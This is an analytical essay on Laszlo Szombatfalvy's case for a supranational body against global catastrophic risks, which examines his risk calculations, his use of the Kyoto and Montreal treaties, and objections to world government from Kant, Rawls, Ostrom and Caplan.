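# Laszlo Szombatfalvy's case for new global governance against catastrophic risks

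## Szombatfalvy and how he assessed catastrophic risk

Laszlo Szombatfalvy (1927–2022), a Hungarian-born Swedish investor, argued that humanity faces a far from negligible risk of catastrophes that could kill or impoverish a large share of people. He believed the world cannot reduce this risk while nation states have final authority over every decision, so it needs a decision-making body above them.

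Szombatfalvy came to the subject late. Born in Budapest, he began a law degree after the Second World War, switched to art because it was the least politically sensitive field, and became a professional illusionist. He fled to Sweden in 1956, the year of the Hungarian uprising against Soviet rule. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*, he went to business school there, found work and began to buy shares. He started in the mid-1960s with 6,000 kronor and left a finance job at Swedish Shell in 1971 to trade full time. He made an optimistic and a pessimistic long-term forecast of each company's dividends, and bought shares whose price looked low for the risk. Daily News Hungary's *Swedish businessman of Hungarian origin offers money* gives his average return as 30 per cent a year over 45 years. At that rate, 6,000 kronor would grow to about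 800 million, which roughly fits the billion he reportedly had by 2013.

Szombatfalvy was interested in world politics before he retired from the market. Anders Wijkman, a former member of the European Parliament, gives an early example in his foreword to Szombatfalvy's *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time*, a short book published in Swedish in 2009 and in English in 2010. In the early 1980s, when Brezhnev and Reagan were in power, Szombatfalvy telephoned Wijkman, who then worked at the Red Cross. He wanted to pay for a feature film, to be shown in cinemas worldwide, that would rouse opinion against nuclear weapons and promote a new world order. Cost was no problem, and he hoped for a director like Ingmar Bergman. Wijkman tried to find one but couldn't, and the film was never made. Szombatfalvy took up the cause again in his book. In 2012 he gave 500 million kronor to create the Global Challenges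 Foundation, which later ran a prize competition for new models of global decision-making.

A global catastrophic risk is one that threatens a large part of humanity. Nastranis (2017) reports in *A Swedish Billionaire Invites Ideas for a New UN* that the foundation once set the threshold at a threat to the survival of a tenth of the world's population. That is now more than 800 million people. Global governance is the rules, institutions and practices by which people handle world problems. It already exists without a world government, which would be a single political authority with the power to make and enforce law over all states. In an intergovernmental organisation, states cooperate and are mostly bound only by what they have agreed to. Szombatfalvy thought the world lacked supranational decision-making, in which a body's decisions bind all its member states, including those that voted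 against them.

### The four mega-problems and population growth

Szombatfalvy sorts the dangers into four "mega-problems": environmental damage, climate change, political violence and poverty. He first includes climate change in environmental damage, then separates it because it had become a political issue at the highest level. Political violence covers war, civil war, genocide, forced migration and terrorism, but weapons of mass destruction worry him most in this category.

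Poverty fits poorly on Szombatfalvy's list of mega-problems, as he partly admits when he writes that it poses no direct threat to mankind. He includes it because it already kills more people than the other problems combined, and because it contributes to disease, migration and conflict. Mega-problems are therefore a broader category than global catastrophic risks. They can include harms already under way, and a method for weighing uncertain future events adds little to the assessment of those.

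Szombatfalvy calls climate change the greatest threat humanity has ever faced, and ranks political violence below both climate change and other environmental damage. Kemp's *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* quotes a 1988 Toronto conference declaration that ranked climate risks second to global nuclear war. Szombatfalvy doesn't calculate which threat is greater, because he sees little sense in estimating the chance of a third world war. He argues from near misses instead. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five, assumed a technical fault and did not pass on the alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning.

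Szombatfalvy's treatment of environmental damage has a worse gap. He rates the probability of catastrophe there as very high because the world has no supranational organisation that could act immediately. He may be right, but this reasoning builds his political conclusion into the risk estimate that is supposed to support it. He uses outside probability estimates only for climate change.

He sees three causes behind all four problems that rarely reach the political agenda: states with too much sovereignty, a public and leaders who misjudge the risks, and population growth, the "basic villain in the drama". More people need more food, energy and land, so they clear more forest and emit more carbon. Heirs divide family farms until the plots are too small to feed a household. Poverty keeps birth rates high through poor schooling and a lack of family planning. He also notes that shortages grow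 faster than populations. If a district needs 100 units of water and has 90, a 10% rise in population increases its need to 110 and doubles the shortage from 10 units to 20.

Szombatfalvy's own figures suggest that population growth matters less for climate than he says. One of his tables groups the world's nations by income. In the poorest group, with 15 per cent of humanity, natural population growth is 2.26 per cent a year, against 0.36 per cent in the richest 15 per cent. But the poorest group emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the richest 12.4. Multiplying emissions per person by population gives the fastest-growing group under 2 per cent of the table's total emissions. Szombatfalvy replies that poor people will not go on accepting so small a share of the world's resources, and that the earth could not support even its present population at rich-country standards. Both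 points are fair, but they mean the danger depends as much on how people will come to live as on how many of them there are.

Most of Szombatfalvy's remedies for population growth are the usual ones: education, health care, jobs for women and family planning. He goes much further in wanting the public to learn that a woman cannot have a human right to more than two children. In 1968, the United Nations conference on human rights in Tehran had proclaimed that parents have a basic right to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have. Szombatfalvy does not explain who would set or enforce a limit. He mentions China as the exception that took serious measures, but does not discuss the coercion they involved. Wijkman has since argued for a milder version. In the newspaper article *Humanity needs to halt both population growth and climate change*, he, Andersson and Götmark blame population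 growth for many environmental problems and ask for development money to make contraceptives available everywhere.

### Damage, probability and the negligible

Szombatfalvy sets out his method in the book's third chapter, starting with an ambiguity in the word "risk". Someone who calls it a great risk to jump five metres down onto a stone floor may mean that the injury would be severe, or that it is likely, or both. Specialists also use the word in different ways. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) lists several technical senses, including the probability of an unwanted event and its statistical expectation value, which is the size of the loss weighted by its probability. Szombatfalvy uses "risk" to mean damage and probability taken together.

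For ordinary economic losses he multiplies the two:

risk = damage × probability

His example is a house fire. In round numbers, if a house costs a million dollars to rebuild and has a one in a thousand chance of burning down in a given year, the risk is 1,000 dollars a year. A fair insurance premium would be the same amount, before the insurer adds its costs and profit.

Szombatfalvy says the central point is that the formula fails when money cannot repair or replace what is lost, as with a human life. In such cases the amount of risk depends more on the damage, and if the damage is extremely large, the probability becomes insignificant. He adds that a mathematician would say infinity times a tiny number is still "very infinite".

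He supports this with a story about two parents in a rather poor country whose small daughter has a rare illness. The illness is sometimes fatal, but an expensive treatment abroad always cures it. The parents have no savings, so they borrow the money and accept five years at a much lower standard of living. Szombatfalvy thinks hardly anyone would believe they would have refused if the chance of death had been a sixth or a thirtieth as large. The parents know that if they refused and she died, they would have to live with having put their own comfort first.

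Taken alone, this rule would forbid almost everything, since even driving to work carries some chance of death. So he treats a probability as negligible when it is so small that people in general act as if it were zero, even though the possible damage is large. He estimates this cut-off from the risks people tolerate. Airlines had about one crash per million flights. He says neither passengers nor authorities would tolerate commercial aviation at one crash per thousand flights, but guesses that they would have accepted at most ten times the actual rate. That is one crash per 100,000 flights, which would have meant almost one a day worldwide. A rough count of deaths and serious injuries per car trip in Sweden gives him a similar figure. He admits that this estimate is unscientific but calls it reasonable, and he applies it only to accidents that kill between one person and several hundred.

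Szombatfalvy starts from the general principle that protection must not cost more than it is worth. For major, irreversible damage, he considers every sacrifice smaller than the potential damage reasonable once the probability is no longer negligible.

Defining "negligible" by behaviour is problematic because most people also act as if the chance of a climate catastrophe were zero, which, read literally, would make that chance negligible too. Szombatfalvy would have to answer that they do not know the odds, whereas air passengers more or less do. That is a decent answer, and it explains why he spends so much of the book complaining that nobody has published a proper risk analysis.

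### The climate calculation

For the odds he turns to a survey of 43 climate experts, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers asked about five tipping points, meaning thresholds beyond which a part of the climate system changes drastically and for good. The experts gave probabilities for three levels of warming by the year 2200, and only those who thought themselves qualified rated each event. Szombatfalvy converted the survey's bar charts into averages:

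| Event | Experts | Below 2.7 °C | 2.7–4.7 °C | 4.7–8.7 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf Stream slows by at least 80% | 22 | 6% | 17% | 34% |
| Greenland's ice melts almost entirely | 15 | 20% | 43% | 67% |
| West Antarctic ice melts and slides into the sea | 15 | 18% | 29% | 49% |
| At least half the Amazon rainforest dies or burns | 14 | 17% | 31% | 45% |
| El Niño periods become more common and stronger | 14 | 8% | 19% | 31% |

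For each event, between 7 and 29 per cent of the experts thought it would not happen or would not be dangerous. He counted their answers as zero, which lowers the averages.

His best point, which is correct, is that the international target of 2 °C falls inside the lowest band, where the experts still gave Greenland's ice a 20 per cent chance of being lost. But the figures don't support his claim that the experts thought it most probable that several of these changes would occur even at the lowest warming. The five probabilities for that band add up to 0.69, so on average the experts expected fewer than one of the five changes.

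He then considers a sceptic who gives the experts only a one per cent chance of being right. For Greenland in the lowest band, the risk is then one per cent of 20 per cent, or one in 500, which is still 200 times the highest accident rate he thinks air passengers would accept. Anyone who wants to do nothing must therefore be more than 99 per cent sure that the experts are wrong, and by a wide margin.

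But his accident figures are per trip, and people make thousands of trips, while his climate figures cover nearly two centuries, so the two are not directly comparable. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, gives an American's odds of dying in a car crash as 1 in 9,395 a year and 1 in 120 over a lifetime. So people do live with a risk of nearly one per cent when it is spread over many trips. A 20 per cent chance spread evenly over 190 years is about 1 in 850 a year. That is still high, at eleven times the annual risk on American roads, but far below the factor of a thousand that Szombatfalvy gives even on an optimistic view of the climate. The comparison also leaves out the size of the damage, which would strengthen his case, and its slowness, which would weaken it, since an ice sheet takes centuries or longer to melt.

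Szombatfalvy then tries to estimate the probability of runaway warming, his "nightmare scenario", in which thawing ground and seabed release methane, which warms the planet and frees more methane without end. He uses three published ranges of expected warming for each concentration of greenhouse gases. At 450 parts per million, about the level he believed the atmosphere had reached, the ranges are 1.7 to 3.7 °C, 0.8 to 6.4 °C and 1.4 to 3.1 °C. His source for the temperature that would start the process is a newspaper interview with one Russian permafrost researcher, Sergej Zimov, who thought the critical point might come at two degrees. Szombatfalvy makes a less pessimistic assumption, spreads the possible thresholds along a bell curve, and calculates a probability for each of the three ranges. The results differ, but he says this hardly matters because none of them is negligible.

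Szombatfalvy warns readers to disregard the apparent precision and look only at the order of magnitude. But even an order of magnitude is more than the evidence supports, because half of the sum rests on an interview and an assumed curve. Geoff Mann, in the London Review of Books (2023), objects to this habit of fabricating precision about the climate out of desperation, and would rather take stock of what nobody can know.

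Later climate research supports some of Szombatfalvy's views and weakens others. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence on tipping points in *Science* in 2022 and put the most likely threshold for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets at about 1.5 °C, which supports his distrust of the 2 °C target. There is less support for runaway warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, concluded in 2021 that thawing permafrost will add to warming but will not set off a runaway process. It also expects little further warming from carbon dioxide once net emissions reach zero. Szombatfalvy thought the world would remain in the risk zone even if it stopped emitting, partly because his temperature ranges assume that concentrations stay where they are.

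Szombatfalvy's general complaint has held up better than his nightmare scenario. In a 2026 lecture, reported in the Institute for Futures Studies' *The climate debate underestimates the risk of catastrophic outcomes*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius similarly argued that climate policy must take account of unlikely outcomes if they would be catastrophic.

### The trouble with infinite losses

The remark about infinity was deliberate. In 2015 the foundation published a report called *12 Risks with infinite impact*, in which Armstrong and Pamlin credit Szombatfalvy's work as its basis. But if losses are infinite, multiplying them by their probabilities can't show which risk is worse. Infinity times 20 per cent is infinite, and so is infinity times one in a billion, so two catastrophes with those probabilities would count as equally bad. Halving the larger probability would make no difference,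 since the result would still be infinite.

Szombatfalvy partly recognizes this. He writes that it would be completely wrong to conclude that probability no longer matters, or that there is no reason to make a large risk smaller. To support this, he returns to the example of the parents, who would surely borrow the money even if the treatment only lowered the chance of death. He is right about the parents, but their choice shows that they care about probability, and multiplying by infinity had removed probability from the calculation.

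The difficulty becomes clear if the parents have two sick children and a loan that covers only one treatment. One child has a 30 per cent chance of dying and the other a 1 per cent chance. Either loss would be beyond price, yet no one would hesitate to treat the child at greater risk. Governments are always in this position, because they face several possible disasters with one budget.

The spending rule has the same fault, even for finite losses, because it compares the sacrifice with the whole potential damage and ignores the probability. Suppose a disaster would cause 100 units of damage and has a 1 per cent chance of happening. The rule would justify spending 99 units to prevent an expected loss of 1, and 396 units to prevent four such disasters. Szombatfalvy never calls for spending on that scale. He writes of reducing emissions as much as is reasonable given the costs, and of avoiding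 "unreasonable sacrifices". These limits are sensible, but they come from his judgement and cannot be derived from his rule.

The cut-off removes the most absurd demands by excluding risks whose probability falls below it. Without it, any far-fetched story about the end of the world would justify unlimited spending. But the rule doesn't distinguish between risks above the cut-off, so it treats a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe the same as a one in two chance.

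Szombatfalvy's cut-off for ignoring improbable risks may be too high for global catastrophes. He derived it from accidents that kill at most several hundred people. By his own reasoning, probability matters less as the damage grows, so the cut-off should be lower for a loss of millions of lives and lower still for billions. If the loss really is infinite, no probability above zero is small enough to ignore, so there can be no cut-off in the one case where it was needed.

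Some philosophers reject such cut-offs. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a threshold will either lead people to ignore risks they should not ignore, such as the certain death of somebody, or be unusable for people with limited time and information. Air travel illustrates the first problem. One crash per million flights is a negligible risk to each passenger, but on Szombatfalvy's figures it means a crash somewhere every week or two, so a regulator who treated it as negligible would be ignoring deaths that are practically certain.

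The simplest repair is to treat the loss as enormous rather than infinite. Probability then affects the result again, disasters can be ranked, and spending has a limit. The case for acting on climate change remains strong, because 20 per cent of an enormous loss is still enormous. Nuclear war is harder to fit in because Szombatfalvy declined to give it a probability. Without one, a government cannot use the revised method to decide how much to spend on preventing nuclear war, or whether to fund that before action on climate change.

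## The argument that global problems need a supranational decision-maker

A government that knew the odds of every catastrophe could still act only within its own borders. It could cut its own emissions or give up its own weapons, but it could not make another state do the same. Szombatfalvy builds his political argument on this fact. He put it on the cover of his book as a chain of four statements, and repeats it in chapter 5:

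1. Only global action can solve global problems.
2. Global action requires global decisions.
3. Only a supranational body can make global decisions.
4. No effective supranational body exists today.

Taken literally, these statements imply that nobody can solve any global problem until a supranational decision-maker exists, so a single solved problem would refute them. Szombatfalvy can't have meant that, because in the same chapter he urges leaders to keep negotiating under the present system while they build a better one. He needs only the weaker claim that states act too slowly and do too little without such a body, which the record of past agreements can support or weaken.

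### Why he thinks voluntary agreements fail

Szombatfalvy uses "global problem" to mean one that countries can't solve alone, so the first statement is close to true by definition. Whether all four of his mega-problems qualify is less clear. Carbon dioxide emissions plainly do, since they warm the whole planet wherever they come from. Poverty is more doubtful, because about 800 million people in China left extreme poverty in the four decades after 1980, and most of the decisions behind this were made in China, although foreign trade helped.

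His best support for the second statement is in a box on misleading prices. A company that protects nature at its own expense loses business to competitors that don't, so moral appeals to companies are futile. Governments have to set prohibitions, taxes and fees that apply equally to competitors in all countries.

The same reasoning applies to governments. Suppose 100 equal countries share the atmosphere. Each can spend 10 billion dollars on cutting emissions, which prevents 50 billion dollars of damage spread evenly over all 100. A country that pays gets back only half a billion from its own spending. If all 100 pay, each gains 50 billion, or 40 billion after costs. But a country that stays out while the other 99 pay gains 49.5 billion and spends nothing. Economists call this free riding. A rule that binds all 100 countries would prevent it and leave each 40 billion better off than if nobody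 had acted.

Szombatfalvy names three weaknesses of voluntary agreements. Negotiations drag on while the problem grows, national interests weaken the result, and states can break their promises without facing sanctions. Sovereignty also lets a government treat deforestation or carbon emissions as its own affair. He was blunter about national interests in a 2016 interview with the Swedish business magazine Veckans Affärer. *This Swedish Billionaire Has Issued a $5 Million Award* (Turula, 2016) quotes him as saying that politicians can't agree on climate measures, let alone on how to divide the costs, and that "only short-term national interests dominate".

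Leinen and Bummel explain in *The Need for a Global Government* that states can refuse to join a treaty or leave it later, so negotiators who want every state to take part have to settle for what the least willing will accept. A treaty can therefore achieve little even if nearly every state joins.

### What the United Nations can decide

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. The Assembly can set the UN's budget and admit new members, but on most other matters its resolutions are only recommendations. It can also call states together to negotiate a treaty, which binds those that join. In 2017, 122 states at a UN conference voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear powers has joined, so the ban does not bind them.

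The Security Council has far more power. Its decisions on threats to peace bind every UN member, including the great majority without a seat on it, and it can impose sanctions or authorise the use of force. A decision needs the votes of nine of its fifteen members, and each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto any decision that isn't procedural. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have made climate change a regular part of the Council's security work, although twelve members voted for it.

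The world already has a supranational body in Szombatfalvy's sense, so his fourth statement depends on the word "effective". He has a good case that the Security Council is not effective. Its remit covers threats to peace, but it cannot compel a permanent member or any state that a permanent member protects. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, which leaves the Council close to powerless over one of the dangers that worried him most. The foundation has kept to this diagnosis since his death. In *A system under stress*, the closing chapter of its 2026 risk report, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape write that gridlock, weak enforcement and lack of money hold back even existing institutions.

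### What Kyoto shows

Szombatfalvy takes most of his evidence from the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which industrialised countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to 5.2 per cent below the 1990 level by 2012. He notes that 176 countries had ratified it but that the United States, "the most important country in this matter", had not. World emissions kept rising every year.

The number of ratifications is a poor measure of the treaty's reach, because most of the 176 came from developing countries with no target to meet. China was one of these countries, and according to the appendix to Szombatfalvy's book, it already emitted slightly more carbon dioxide than the United States.

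The countries that did have targets mostly met them. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that the 36 states that took part throughout had together emitted less than they were allowed, though much of the reduction came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin. Under the rules it would have had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 per cent penalty, but it withdrew from the treaty in 2011 and faced no penalty. This is the weakness Szombatfalvy describes. Still, Kyoto failed mainly because the biggest emitters had not committed to targets, and broken commitments contributed little.

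A world body with majority voting would have done better only if a majority had wanted deep cuts and the minority had obeyed. Most states in 1997 were developing countries that refused targets for themselves, and the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any treaty that exempted them. A majority could have imposed cuts on rich countries alone, but the United States would then have had to accept from the world body the same exemption its Senate had just rejected in a treaty. Szombatfalvy assumes that a supranational body would decide in humanity's interest, but majority voting alone can't guarantee that.

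### The governance that already exists

The foundation commissioned a broader survey of how the world handles such risks. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, went through the treaties, agencies and expert networks for each danger. They conclude that international law covers climate change and nuclear weapons but usually lacks clear means of enforcement, and has largely failed to solve the underlying problem of collective action. No central body has the power to foresee such catastrophes or coordinate the response to them. Their findings on individual risks differ widely:

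| Risk | What exists | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Two treaties, which work | None of importance |
| Asteroid impact | Space agencies and experts, linked to a UN committee | Preparing for an actual impact |
| Chemical weapons | A ban, inspections and about 500 staff | Unclear rules on chemicals used by police |
| Biological weapons | A ban and three staff | No inspections |
| Climate change | Treaties with weak means of compliance | No plan for tipping points |
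| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | A non-binding moratorium | Almost no binding law |
| Very large volcanic eruptions | Research networks | No organisation in charge |

This supports Szombatfalvy's view that the system is patchy and weak. But every risk in the table falls under the same system of sovereign states, so sovereignty can't explain why states govern some risks much better than others. Largely the same governments that pay for chemical weapons inspectors failed to agree on inspections for biological weapons. Rhodes and Kemp put the odds of a very large eruption at about 1 in 17,000 a year, and of a globally catastrophic asteroid at 1 in several hundred thousand. Yet asteroids get much more attention, probably because people can see them coming and may be able to deflect them, which nobody can do with a volcano.

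### One binding decision or many coordinated ones

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that only a supranational body can make global decisions, because "global decision" has two meanings. If it means one ruling that binds every state, the claim is almost true by definition. If it means many national decisions that fit together well enough to solve the problem, a supranational body may be unnecessary. Szombatfalvy needs this second meaning when he says that global action requires global decisions, but he needs the single binding ruling when he says that only a supranational body can make them.

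Szombatfalvy's preface gives an example of looser coordination. During the financial crisis, he writes, the heads of the world's central banks cut interest rates sharply in an unusual coordinated action that nobody had ordered. It was an easy case, though, since each bank wanted lower rates at home anyway. In chapter 5 he describes two ways politicians might unite on an effective climate programme without a new body. The public might come to understand the risks and force leaders to act, or a disaster clearly caused by climate change might make everyone see the danger. He expects neither soon, but by allowing for them he accepts that coordinated national decisions could be enough.

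Szombatfalvy is too hard on past agreements when he writes that talks on nuclear disarmament and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons have had no results. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, and agreements between Washington and Moscow account for much of the fall. Rhodes and Kemp call this a notable success, but add that enough weapons remain for an all-out war to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The agreements were also fragile, and the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026.

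Progress can even come without any agreement. In his last chapter Szombatfalvy allows that cheap solar power might solve the energy problem, but he treats this as luck that nobody should rely on. Solar electricity has since become about 90 per cent cheaper, largely because Germany subsidised demand and China built factories, each for its own reasons and without a decision by any global body. World emissions have still not fallen much, if at all, so policy is still needed, but cheap solar power has done more for the climate than most of the summits he followed.

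### The ozone layer

Szombatfalvy himself describes the clearest success, the protection of the ozone layer. Industrial chemicals containing chlorine had thinned the layer, which shields life on land from ultraviolet light. Researchers quickly found the cause, the danger was pressing and the remedy was fairly cheap, so most countries passed laws against the chemicals. Szombatfalvy also stresses luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, said that if industry had used bromine instead of chlorine, the layer would have disappeared over the whole globe.

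Those national laws followed from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty Szombatfalvy does not name. Every country has since joined it. The United Nations (2018) says the ozone layer is healing and expects it to recover by around the middle of the century.

The low cost of phasing out the chemicals does much to explain why governments agreed to do it. The luck with bromine doesn't explain this, because it only limited the damage before anyone noticed it. In 2007 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the Montreal and Kyoto treaties, using estimates of what each would mean for the United States. Phasing out the chemicals would cost the country about 21 billion dollars and bring it benefits of more than a trillion, even if no other country acted. For Kyoto, the estimated cost was 325 billion dollars and the benefit 12 billion. These figures are open to dispute, especially the low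 value they put on avoiding climate damage, but the contrast is too large to be an accident of method. The United States, the largest economy, thus stood to gain from acting alone on ozone, whereas no country did in the example of the 100 countries.

The treaty also dealt with free riders. Members could not trade the banned chemicals with non-members, so staying out became expensive. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes.

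The treaty also has a voting rule that resembles what Szombatfalvy wanted. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. According to the text reproduced by METI, Japan's economy ministry, they must first make every effort to agree, but as a last resort two-thirds of those voting can decide. Originally, that two-thirds also had to account for at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals. A later amendment, published by the UN's environment programme, UNEP, replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. Under the treaty text from UNEP, the decision binds all members and normally takes effect six months after they receive notice of it. A country that voted against it must comply or leave the treaty.

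By most accounts the members have always reached consensus and never used the vote. The voting rule may still have mattered, since a government has less reason to hold out if it knows the others can outvote it. But the rule doesn't apply to adding a new chemical, which requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it.

This rule supports Szombatfalvy's case by showing that states will accept binding majority decisions and that a treaty that includes them can work. But it is also a problem for his four-step argument. If the members' meeting counts as a supranational body, then an effective one already exists and the fourth statement is false. If it doesn't count, because it handles one problem and lets members leave, then states solved a global problem without a supranational body and the third statement is false.

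Szombatfalvy could avoid this problem by dropping the idea that one body must deal with everything. He comes close in chapter 5, where he hopes for a supranational organisation only for the climate. A climate treaty with the Montreal Protocol's voting rule would fit that description and be a much smaller step than the global legal order he recommends in the next chapter.

### Asteroids and Atlantic currents

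Mineur and colleagues point out that states mount a coordinated international response when the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth exceeds 1 per cent. Nothing similar exists for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that includes the Gulf Stream and carries heat to northern Europe, although they consider that risk far higher.

The asteroid arrangements faced a test in early 2025, when the estimated chance that 2024 YR4, an object about 60 metres across, would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to around 3 per cent. An international warning network issued an alert, observatories in many countries tracked the object, and within weeks the estimate had fallen almost to zero. None of this needed a supranational body. The network can't give orders to anyone, and Rhodes and Kemp write that national space agencies and research institutes carry out most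 of the work.

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett explains why some global problems are easier to solve than others. One capable country can deflect an asteroid for everybody, and would want to for its own sake. The climate depends on the sum of all countries' emissions, so each country can wait for others to cut theirs. Wiping out a disease depends on the country that does least, because the disease can spread again from there. States eradicated smallpox with coordination from the World Health Organization, which had no power to compel them. Szombatfalvy's argument is strongest for problems like the climate and weakest for problems like asteroids.

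The comparison with asteroids is therefore less damning than it looks. The climate experts Szombatfalvy relied on put the chance of a drastic slowing of the Gulf Stream well above 1 per cent, so a similar alarm would have gone off long ago. But a few agencies can provide the extra telescope time and perhaps the spacecraft needed after an asteroid alarm. An alarm about the Atlantic would call mainly for faster emission cuts, which governments have promised but are not delivering. Governments could close some of the gap without a new authority, for instance by measuring the currents jointly and planning for failed harvests in Europe. That would still leave the old dispute over who should cut emissions and who should pay.

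### Many authorities and the problem of free riders

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, thought it a mistake to wait for one global solution. She had studied villages that managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without central government control. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she argued for a system with many centres of decision, in which cities, regions, companies and states all act at once, each at its own level. Cutting emissions often brings local gains, such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills, so people have reasons to start before a treaty exists. They can also try different methods, copy what works, and build the trust that a later agreement will need.

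Len Fisher and Anders Sandberg raised a related objection in the journal Global Policy in 2022. They complain that reformers tend to start from a system they favour, when they should first work out what conditions any system must meet to cope with catastrophic risks. Szombatfalvy is open to this criticism because the need for a supranational body is one of his premises, so his argument can't show that such a body is better than the alternatives. He does better in chapter 6, where he says that if no design can rule out abuse, people should compare the risks of the best available system with those of the present one. But he still compares only two options, leaving out a network of overlapping treaties and authorities.

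Szombatfalvy's obvious reply is that voluntary schemes invite free riding. Leinen and Bummel think that, for this reason, taxes on currency trading and on billionaires' wealth can't work piecemeal. A city that cuts its emissions may also just drive a factory to another country. Ostrom listed both free riding and such leakage among the problems of her approach. The villages she studied are weaker evidence here than they first seem, because they could watch their members, fine those who took too much and keep outsiders off the pasture, while no one can stop a country from using the atmosphere.

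States can, however, penalize free riding without a world authority, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade. The European Union is now trying something similar for the climate. Since January 2026, its importers of steel, cement and some other goods have been liable for a charge on the carbon emitted in making them, so foreign producers gain less by avoiding climate rules at home. The method suits traded goods and depends on control over access to a large market. It would do little about nuclear weapons, or about a state too big to need the trade. It also relied on a supranational body, though a regional one with 27 members. The Union adopted the charge in 2023 by a majority vote that bound Poland, which had voted against it.

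## What the new body would be, and the objections to world government

The European Union could outvote Poland because its treaties specify who votes, on what, and how much each vote counts. Szombatfalvy's plan for the world doesn't specify these things. He presents it in chapter 6 of his book, "Global legal system – sooner or later", which the Global Challenges Foundation has put online, and describes the institutions in about a page.

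### An assembly, courts and the only army

Szombatfalvy wants a neutral assembly that makes binding decisions on global and international questions. International courts would settle conflicts between nations, and in some cases between ethnic groups. A neutral law enforcement body would replace all national armed forces. States would continue to exist and lose only as much sovereignty as it takes to stop them from unjustifiably harming each other or humanity.

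He includes the armed force because of nuclear weapons. Without them, he argues, the United States would be far stronger than any other country in conventional arms, so any nuclear power that distrusts Washington has a reason to keep its warheads. He concludes that nuclear disarmament can work only as part of total disarmament, with a legal order to settle the disputes that countries now settle by force.

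He wants the body as soon as possible and expects it "sooner or later", but gives no date. He thinks the logical route is a thoroughly reformed United Nations. He doesn't say who would sit in the assembly, how it would vote, who would pay for it, whether a state could leave, or what the enforcement body would do about a nuclear power that refused to disarm. He says the rules must be "watertight", so that no state or group of states can force through decisions that benefit it at others' expense. He regards the lack of a detailed proposal for such a system as the most difficult real obstacle.

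The population figures in his appendix show how hard it would be to draft the voting rules. Of the 195 states he counts, 112 have fewer than 10 million inhabitants each and together hold about 5 per cent of the world's population. If every state had one vote, these 112 would have a majority and could make the other 95 per cent of humanity pay for anything. If votes followed population, the six largest countries (China, India, the United States, Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan) would have a majority and could do the same to everyone else. The assembly could require both majorities, roughly as the European Union does, but then either group could block any decision.

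James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The more people have to agree, the smaller the danger that some will impose a harmful decision on others, but the harder it is to decide anything. Only unanimity rules out abuse by a majority, and Szombatfalvy wants to move away from it, so no assembly of the kind he wants can fully prevent such abuse.

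### Is it a world government?

Szombatfalvy denies that he wants a united states of the world, which he thinks is impractical because nations differ too much in language, culture, economy and political system. But he proposes a single authority that would make law for all states and have the force to back it up. That is a world government by the usual definition, though one with a limited remit.

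The European Union regulates far more of ordinary life than Szombatfalvy's assembly would, from food labels to farm subsidies, but it has no army. Its governments now decide most matters in the Council by qualified majority, and a critic in Hungarian Review's *CAN WE HAVE IT ALL?* complains that this undermines democracy. The Union relies on national courts and officials to apply its law. It can fine a disobedient government but not overpower it, and a member can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. Szombatfalvy's body would command the only army on earth. In that respect it would be more centralised than even the early United States, where the states kept their own militias.

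### Tyranny

Immanuel Kant warned in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so that a universal monarchy would turn into a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He settled for a voluntary league of states. John Rawls agreed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire whose regions kept fighting for their freedom. The limited remit Szombatfalvy proposes for the new body would make rebellion less likely, since regions would run most of their own affairs, but it would offer little protection against despotism, because a body with the only army could extend its own remit.

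The economist Bryan Caplan explains in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) why a world tyranny might last. The subjects of twentieth-century totalitarian states, and eventually some of their leaders, could see that people lived better in other countries. Under a world state, there would be no other countries to compare with their own. Nor could anyone flee abroad, as Szombatfalvy did when he escaped a dictatorship in 1956.

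Caplan guesses there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. The exact figures are not reliable, but he seems right that the risk is higher with fewer independent countries.

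The foundation's 2015 report, by Armstrong and Pamlin, includes "future bad global governance" among its twelve risks. They distinguish between failing to solve problems that better governance could solve and actively making things worse, for instance by building a global totalitarian state. They give no probability for either. Szombatfalvy's book is almost entirely about the first kind of failure. He calls the disadvantages of a global legal order "in theory almost non-existent", and the only losers he names are undemocratic leaders and politicians who want special positions of power.

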